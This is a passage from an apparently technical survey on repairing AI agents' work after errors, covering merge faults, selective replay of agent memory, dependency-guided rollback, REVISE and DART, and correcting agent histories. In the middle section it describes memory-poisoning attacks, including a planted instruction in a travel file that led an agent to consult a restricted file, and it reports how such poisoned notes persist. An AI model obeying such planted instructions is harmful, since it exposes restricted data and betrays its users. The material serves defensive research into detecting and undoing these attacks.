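We can learn little about the shared history from the difference, because both agents had it. The agent with the basic tools failed all three trials of each of three requests, which involved properties those tools couldn't set, such as the position of a title. The scoring also didn't check for unrequested changes elsewhere in the film, so it doesn't fully test the third condition for a selective repair. All the edits to be undone were the user's own, and the user said which ones to undo.

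### Edits that merge cleanly but are wrong together

A three-way merge checks whether changes overlap in the text, but not whether they make sense together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) gives a small example. One agent writes code that calls a function named `wrap1`, while another renames that function to `bracket1`. The edits are in different places, so Git merges them without a conflict, but the program fails because `wrap1` no longer exists. *CooperBench* (2026) records a case in which merging two agents' work produced no conflicts, even though one agent's additions were missing from the result.

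A repair can cause the same kind of fault. Suppose that at 11:00 Maria had also added a pack of ten B at 10 percent off, using the false price of 4. She would have entered 10 × 4 × 0.9 = 36. The merge would restore the price of B to 40 and keep her new row, because the two changes don't overlap. The company would then sell the pack for 36 instead of 360.

The merge would satisfy a strict reading of the second condition, since Maria's row survived unchanged, but the row depended on the bad edit. To catch this, a repair needs a record of what Maria read before she wrote. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to teams of coding agents. Its system, STORM, records the version of every file an agent reads. It rejects a write if any of those files has changed since, even if the agent is writing to a different one. The agent then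 receives the current content and tries again.

Liu and colleagues compared this with giving each agent its own copy of the project and merging the copies at the end. On 16 software projects, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5 percent of each project's tests with STORM and 63.8 percent with separate copies. STORM also did better with the two other models tested. The results suggest that conflicts are easier to resolve as they arise than after several agents have built on incompatible assumptions, but a repair usually starts hours after the conflicts arise.

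It can still use the same records in reverse. Once the repair changes B, it can find every later edit whose author had read the false price and mark those edits for review, even if the merge succeeded. It can also run checks on the merged result, as software projects do with tests. A price list could have a rule that a pack of ten must cost at least half as much as ten single items, which would catch the pack at 36.

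A model could propose how to resolve an overlap, but it should be allowed to leave it for a person. *Merge-Bench* (2026), which tests models on merge conflicts, notes that a wrong merge is worse for a programmer than an unresolved one. The more cautious models in its tests left 40 to 86 percent of conflicts unresolved, while some others left almost none. In a repair, a wrong merge could replace a colleague's correction without anyone noticing.

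### When a person relied on the false quote

The repair should keep Maria's 14:00 booking because it is a later legitimate change, even though she relied on the false quote. A repair can't rerun her decision, so it is useful to ask her what she wants to do now.

The repair should leave the van booking in place, tell Maria what has changed and record her answer as a new action. Cancelling the van automatically could incur a fee or lose a delivery slot that the customer still needs. Keeping it without telling Maria could send a van to a customer who refuses to pay 465. If a second repair follows, it can treat Maria's answer as a decision she made with the right figure.

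Maria's best choice may depend on the customer, who hasn't yet accepted the corrected price. She needs to know that the correction has gone out and how long she has to cancel the van. If the deadline is 16:00 and the customer hasn't replied, she has to weigh the cancellation fee against the chance of a wasted trip.

People also need to see what a change will affect. In a study for *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants were uncomfortable correcting one of an agent's steps because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later steps. The researchers' tool, Pista, therefore regenerates the later steps in a separate branch so the user can compare the two outcomes. A repair could similarly show Maria the order before and after the correction. It could recalculate the total in the new version, but would have to leave her booking marked as undecided.

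Her answer also determines how far the repair has to go. If she keeps the booking as it is, nothing changes for the delivery firm or the driver, so nobody needs to contact them. If she changes the van or the date, the repair continues from her new decision. This works like Retro's equivalence check, with Maria's answer taking the place of a rerun.

### Limiting the number of notices

People in a busy office could get so many notices like Retro's emails about changed terminal text that they stop reading them. Suppose 40 colleagues opened the price file between 09:00 and 14:00. Six of them looked up B, and two of those six then made a booking or an offer. A notice to everyone who opened the file would be irrelevant to at least 34 people.

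Comparing what each person saw with the repaired version can shorten the list of people to notify. Somebody who looked up only C after the 09:05 edit doesn't need to be notified. Among the people who saw a false value, those whose decisions can still be changed should be told first. One message can cover several changes that affect the same person.

The message can be very short. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) describes a system for people and agents working on a shared design canvas. The system separates the agent's changes from the user's and sums up each stage in a sentence of fewer than ten words. Maria's notice could read "The quote should be 465, not 105", with a link to her booking and the cancellation deadline.

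Choosing the recipients is harder, because most systems record who opened a file but not which prices they looked at. A colleague might have read the false price and repeated it to a customer by phone, leaving no trace in any log. A note left beside B in the price file for a few days could reach people who can't be identified from the logs.

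## Selective replay tested on agents' memories and plans

Researchers have mostly tested the steps of a repair one at a time. Only a few studies test a single system that traces, undoes and reruns an agent's work. These systems mainly repair the agent's own memory or an unfinished task, which is easier than repairing a price file that other people are using. Memory here means notes that the harness saves in one session and adds to the context in later ones. A harness may keep many separate notes and retrieve the relevant ones, or keep a single summary that it updates as the work goes on.

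### Uyar's selective revocation and replay

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, describes a system that removes a malicious instruction from an agent's memory and keeps the legitimate notes:

1. The harness logs every user message, tool result and stored note, and links each note to the items it came from.
2. After an attack, someone names the suspicious items, such as a file the agent read.
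3. The system finds every stored note that descends from those items and revokes it.
4. It replays the memory writes that produced the revoked notes, with the suspicious material removed from their inputs. Nothing else runs again.
5. If it can't clean a write's inputs, it falls back to full rollback of the memory, then reruns everything that happened after the checkpoint.

In one test, an agent read a travel reference file containing a planted instruction to look up future expense questions in a restricted file. It saved that instruction as a note and also saved a legitimate fact about contractors' expenses. The repair revoked four notes and replayed two memory writes. Afterwards, the agent consulted the public policy again and still remembered the fact about contractors.

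The main test covered eight sequences of tasks and used a fixed program in place of the language model so that every run was repeatable. The table gives the results for openly worded attacks. Retention measures how accurately the agent later answered questions that relied on legitimate stored facts.

| Method | Attack still works | Retention | Model calls, separate notes | Model calls, rolling summary |
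|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke without replay | no | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback and rerun | no | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | no | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Selective replay kept as much as rollback did, but used 9 calls after detection instead of 17. Doing nothing took 8 calls, presumably for the follow-up sessions, so selective replay seems to have added about 1 call and rollback about 9. With a rolling summary, selective replay saved no calls because the system fell back to rollback every time. This is probably because each summary builds on the last, so one bad instruction affects every later version.

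Uyar then ran the system with a real model, the fairly small Qwen2.5 14B, on a local machine. The attack succeeded in all six runs without repair and in none of the six runs with repair, and the repaired agents kept the legitimate facts each time. The test covered only two task sequences, each run three times, and Uyar chose the settings where the method was strongest. The agent could search and read local files but couldn't change anything outside its memory.

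Keeping legitimate memories can be harder than removing bad ones. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory store, harness and model. The bad memory was gone in 86.3 percent of the poisoned cases, but the legitimate memories survived in 62.5 percent.

### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

Uyar also gives a short argument that the repair is correct. If four assumptions hold, the repaired memory would be the same whatever the revoked items had contained. Each assumption is harder to meet in an office than in the test.

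**All influence between sessions passes through logged notes.** Uyar ensured this by giving the agent read-only files. The pricing agent, however, can write to the price file, so a later session could read the false price there even after a repair had cleaned the agent's memory. People can also carry information between sessions. If Maria saw the quote for 105 and mentioned that figure to the agent the next day, the log would record her message as a new input with no link to the supplier's email.

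Selective replay assumes that the links between notes are complete. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that withdraws every stored item descended from a bad one, rebuilds what it can and returns only items that pass its checks. With complete links, the system left no affected item in use. When the researchers dropped 1 percent of the links, 17.7 percent of the affected items stayed in use, and at 5 percent the figure was 61.8 percent. A single missing link can hide everything that descends from it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that links are hard to record when a model turns several experiences into a general rule.

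**The named roots include every real one.** In Uyar's tests, the researcher supplied the root, usually one malicious file read. A model can sometimes find it. In *ElephantAgent* (2026), a model auditing the log identified the right step in all 10 trials of a planted attack. But the planted notice was easier to find than a plausible price would be, and the system then restored a whole checkpoint.

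A model may write a different note during replay, although the proposition assumes that replay is deterministic. This matters less for safety than the proposition suggests, since a random choice made from clean inputs doesn't bring the attack back. It matters more for retention, because the model might not save the contractor fact again.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems that mark old facts as invalid instead of deleting them. None enforced the mark by default. Revoked facts could outrank their replacements when an agent searched its memory, and agents then acted on the revoked facts.

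Even a complete withdrawal can leave the agent missing information. After a source was corrected, Zhao, Dai and colleagues rebuilt 45.1 percent of the potentially repairable items on one benchmark and 33.1 percent on another. After a source was deleted, they rebuilt 22.4 and 5.1 percent. Trying to rebuild everything would have recovered only slightly more.

### Sparing conclusions that have another source

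Uyar's system revokes every note derived from a suspicious item, even if the agent had another good reason to write it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that can spare such notes. Its method, dependency-guided rollback repair, also covers the claims, plans and tool calls in the session that went wrong.

The repair starts from faulty memories that someone has already identified and follows the recorded links to everything they may have affected. A step isn't suspect merely because it happened later. For each affected claim, plan, answer or memory change, the method then applies this rule:

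supported = at least one cited source is neither faulty, nor affected, nor a user's message

The repair keeps supported steps and invalidates the others. It reruns only the affected steps that the final answer depends on. It also reruns the step that produced the faulty memory if that step is in the log.

Suppose the false price had reached the pricing agent through a saved note, and the agent's plan to set C to 13 cited both that note and an invoice listing C at 13. The invoice would be enough to keep the plan and the edit. If the owner's request were the only other support, the edit would remain suspect, because the method treats a user's message as the trigger for a step, not as evidence for it.

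The rule is lenient in other ways. It keeps a step if one trusted source supports any part of it. For example, it keeps a travel plan with a destination and a budget if a trusted source supports only the destination, even though the budget may be false. The method also treats any memory as reliable unless someone has identified it as faulty.

In one customer-support case, an agent updating a summary wrongly changed a refund window from 30 days to 45. The links led to 21 affected items. The repair deleted the bad summary, reran the update and the steps behind the answer, and returned the correct 30 days. It kept four later memories because they had independent support.

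The main test used 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support, with GPT-4o as the model. The researchers planted false memories, outdated ones, another user's memories and faulty summaries. They compared the method with six alternatives, including doing nothing. The table shows the three strongest alternatives and two variants of the method. The researchers measured recurrence only on cases with a correct answer, by loading the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asking the last question again.

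| Method | Correct after repair | Failed again on reuse | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Same, without the support check | 88.0% | 26.5% | 6.5 |
| Same, but rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |
| A model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Repair of the session, not the memory | 60.7% | 34.1% | 4.7 |
| Full memory reset | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |

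The support check slightly reduced the number of correct answers, but it raised the survival rate of legitimate memories from 98.6 to 100 percent and saved some model calls. The test provides little evidence of how well the method separates good derived memories from bad ones, because 141 of the 143 it examined had trusted support and it quarantined none. Most of the memory repair consisted of deleting the faults the researchers had named.

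The more serious weakness is recurrence. For outdated memories, the failure recurred after 78.1 percent of the apparently successful repairs. This figure includes cases where the new fact was missing as well as cases where the old one returned, so some repairs may have removed the old fact without storing the new one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* also warns that passing a test immediately after a repair doesn't show what will happen once the agent resumes updating its memory.

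The advantage over a model-planned repair also depends on the model. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the method recovered 73.3 percent of cases and the model-planned repair 74.0 percent. With Qwen3.6-27B, the method recovered 66.0 percent and the model-planned repair 61.3 percent. On 50 further cases adapted from an existing memory benchmark, most with several false memories, the method recovered 68 percent with GPT-4o, and the next best method recovered 54 percent.

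### REVISE: keeping finished work when a request changes

Sometimes the request itself causes the problem, and the user corrects it while the agent is still working. In *REVISE*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that identifies which parts of the work can be kept.

REVISE records which fields of the shared data each step read, and whether the step used them as content or to decide what to do next. When the user changes a field, REVISE finds the steps that read it and everything that depends on them. Suppose an agent is preparing an order and the owner changes the discount on B. The total and the quote are affected, but a check of the customer's address isn't. What happens to each step depends on how far it has got:

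| State of the step | Affected by the change | Not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | run again | reuse the result |
| Running | cancel, then run again if still needed | let it continue |
| Not started | hold back, then run on the new data if still needed | start as planned |

Another change may arrive before a step finishes, so REVISE checks every result again before committing it and holds back tool effects until that check passes. If it can't determine exactly what a step read, it reruns more of the work, up to the whole job.

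Qi and colleagues checked 15,939 runs, and all of them matched what a restart on the latest request would have produced. Of these, 15,000 were tests of a busy server and 300 were designed to create awkward timing, such as a change arriving just before a commit. In two agent frameworks, REVISE made 40.6 to 56.0 percent fewer model calls than a full restart, and 31.3 to 43.6 percent fewer than rerunning everything after the earliest conflict.

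Making fewer calls didn't make the job much faster. In one framework, the median completion time was 5.9 percent shorter than with a rerun from the earliest conflict, and replays of real coding work showed no measurable difference. Skipping work on one branch doesn't shorten the user's wait if another branch is still running.

There may also be few opportunities to use this. In 5,825 recorded coding sessions, the researchers found 118 in which a later message waited for the agent while work was still under way. They read 30 of these messages closely and judged 20 to be real revisions. Only 6 of those 20 appeared to leave an independent branch worth keeping.

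REVISE's task is easier than repairing the wrong price, because the user states exactly what has changed and most effects are still staged. This approach would fit well if the owner clarified at 09:10 that B should cost 36, but by 14:00 the customer has the quote and Maria has booked a van.

### DART: when a local restore is no longer valid

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with a failure discovered after later steps have used an earlier step's result. In its example, an agent reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, then picks one and sends invitations. The calendar data turns out to have been out of date. The software can easily restore the first task and run it again, but the new list may not include the time in the invitations.

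DART checks four conditions before it accepts a point as a possible place to restart:

- It can identify exactly which run of which subtask failed.
- The subtask had reached a complete handover at that point, with no choice left open.
- Restarting there would rerun only that subtask.
- The rules for the subtask allow its effects to be rolled back.

It then checks whether any later step has committed work based on the failed subtask's output. If one has, it skips the local restore and reruns the whole task. In the calendar example, the invitations would trigger a full rerun.

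The researchers injected errors into navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks. When the agent had already committed some work, DART recovered by rerunning a median of 1 or 2 steps, compared with 16.5 to 29 for rerunning the whole task. Going back to the start of the failed subtask never worked in these cases.

Across five kinds of task, 47 attempted recoveries reached the final check. DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and the researchers' audit found no unsafe restores or unnecessary blocks. But people had written and reviewed the rules for each subtask in advance, and the audit used specifications from the same team. The result shows that DART applies good rules correctly, but someone must still write them for every kind of work.

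Yang and colleagues also tested restores built on LangGraph, a common agent framework. These restores failed in the main scheduling comparison but succeeded with all five models on a scheduling case in another set of runs, so they don't fail on every scheduling task.

For the wrong price, DART would not restore the 09:00 step alone, because the script and the quote already depend on its result. That is sensible, but the fallback of rerunning the whole task is less so, because it would send the customer a second quote, just as it would send a second round of meeting invitations. A full rerun is safe only if repeating the outside actions does no harm or someone deals with the original ones, although Yang and colleagues call it "always safe". DART also needs a visible error to start the recovery, and the false price produced none.

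### What the tests left out

| Study | What it repaired | Who named the root | Outside effects | Later human edits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyar | stored notes and summaries | the researcher | none | none | 9 model calls, against 17 for rollback |
| Zhao, Dai and colleagues | stored items derived from a bad one | the researchers | none repaired | none | 57 to 76% of the cost of trying to rebuild everything |
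| Wang, Yu and colleagues | memories and the failed session's answer | the researchers | not undone; assumes tools can be reset or compensated | none | 5.7 model calls, against 9.8 for a model-planned repair |
| Qi and colleagues | work in progress | the user, by changing the request | staged until commit | changed requests, but no edits to the work | 31 to 44% fewer calls than rerunning from the earliest conflict |
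| Yang and colleagues | one failed subtask | the system, after a visible error | present; can block the restore | none | 1 to 2 steps, against 16.5 to 29 for a full rerun |

No study in the table required its method to find the cause of harm that raised no error, or to keep a colleague's later edits. The amounts of work reported also can't be compared across rows, because each study counted different kinds of work and compared its method with a different alternative.

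*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that also traces outside actions. When a false belief is withdrawn, the system finds every tool call that relied on it. If the belief was that a customer deserved a refund, the system lists the refund for compensation or logs it as irreversible. It doesn't carry out the compensation itself, but the list would still help whoever has to correct the quote for 105.

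### Cleaning the history while the error remains

In one of the shopping cases that Wang, Yu and colleagues tested, a false memory overstated a shop's price. The repair deleted the memory and queried the shop again, which returned the right price. That worked because the error existed only in the agent's memory. Rereading the price file after the 09:00 edit would return 4, because the agent had changed the file as well.

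In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's history and its surroundings disagree. They paused an agent in AppWorld, the collection of simulated apps, just after it had changed a database. They then independently varied whether the history contained a success or failure message and whether the database contained the change. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. The table shows how often they completed the whole task, over 1,040 runs.

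| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

A success message lowered the completion rate from 45 to 28 percent when the change was missing, and raised it from 38 to 49 percent when the change was present. In tasks where the change added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added a duplicate row in 51 percent of runs when the history falsely reported failure, compared with 4 percent when it correctly reported success. Six of the eight models tested clearly showed the overall pattern.

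The wording may explain part of the difference, because the failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was the app's usual confirmation. The researchers also created these mismatches on purpose, but they arise naturally too. In another benchmark, where agents fill in plans, 1,074 runs ended with the agent declaring the task done. In 393 of them, the plan held a wrong value that the agent's history recorded as successfully set.

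Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 paused runs from that benchmark and tried two ways of correcting the agent's history while leaving a wrong value in its plan. Rewriting the history to show the agent entering the right value lowered its score on the next few entries from 50 to 44 percent. Leaving the mistake visible and adding a truthful note with the right value raised the score to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a note without useful content. Most of that gain came from the entry the note named, so the note helped the agent fix one known error more than it improved the rest of its work.

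A repair therefore has to change the agent's history and its surroundings together. Zhuang and colleagues' AgentRewind returns the context and the project's files to the same checkpoint, which keeps them consistent as long as nothing has left the machine. Selective repair is harder because some effects of the mistake remain.

In the price example, once the price and the total are right, the repair should replace the false material in the agent's context and memory with a short factual note that B was wrongly set to 4 and is now 40, that the customer received a quote for 105, and that a correction to 465 is waiting for approval. The note should leave out the wording of the supplier's email, so the agent doesn't read the false instruction again. It would be a mistake to give the agent a history in which the 09:00 edit and the 12:05 email never happened.
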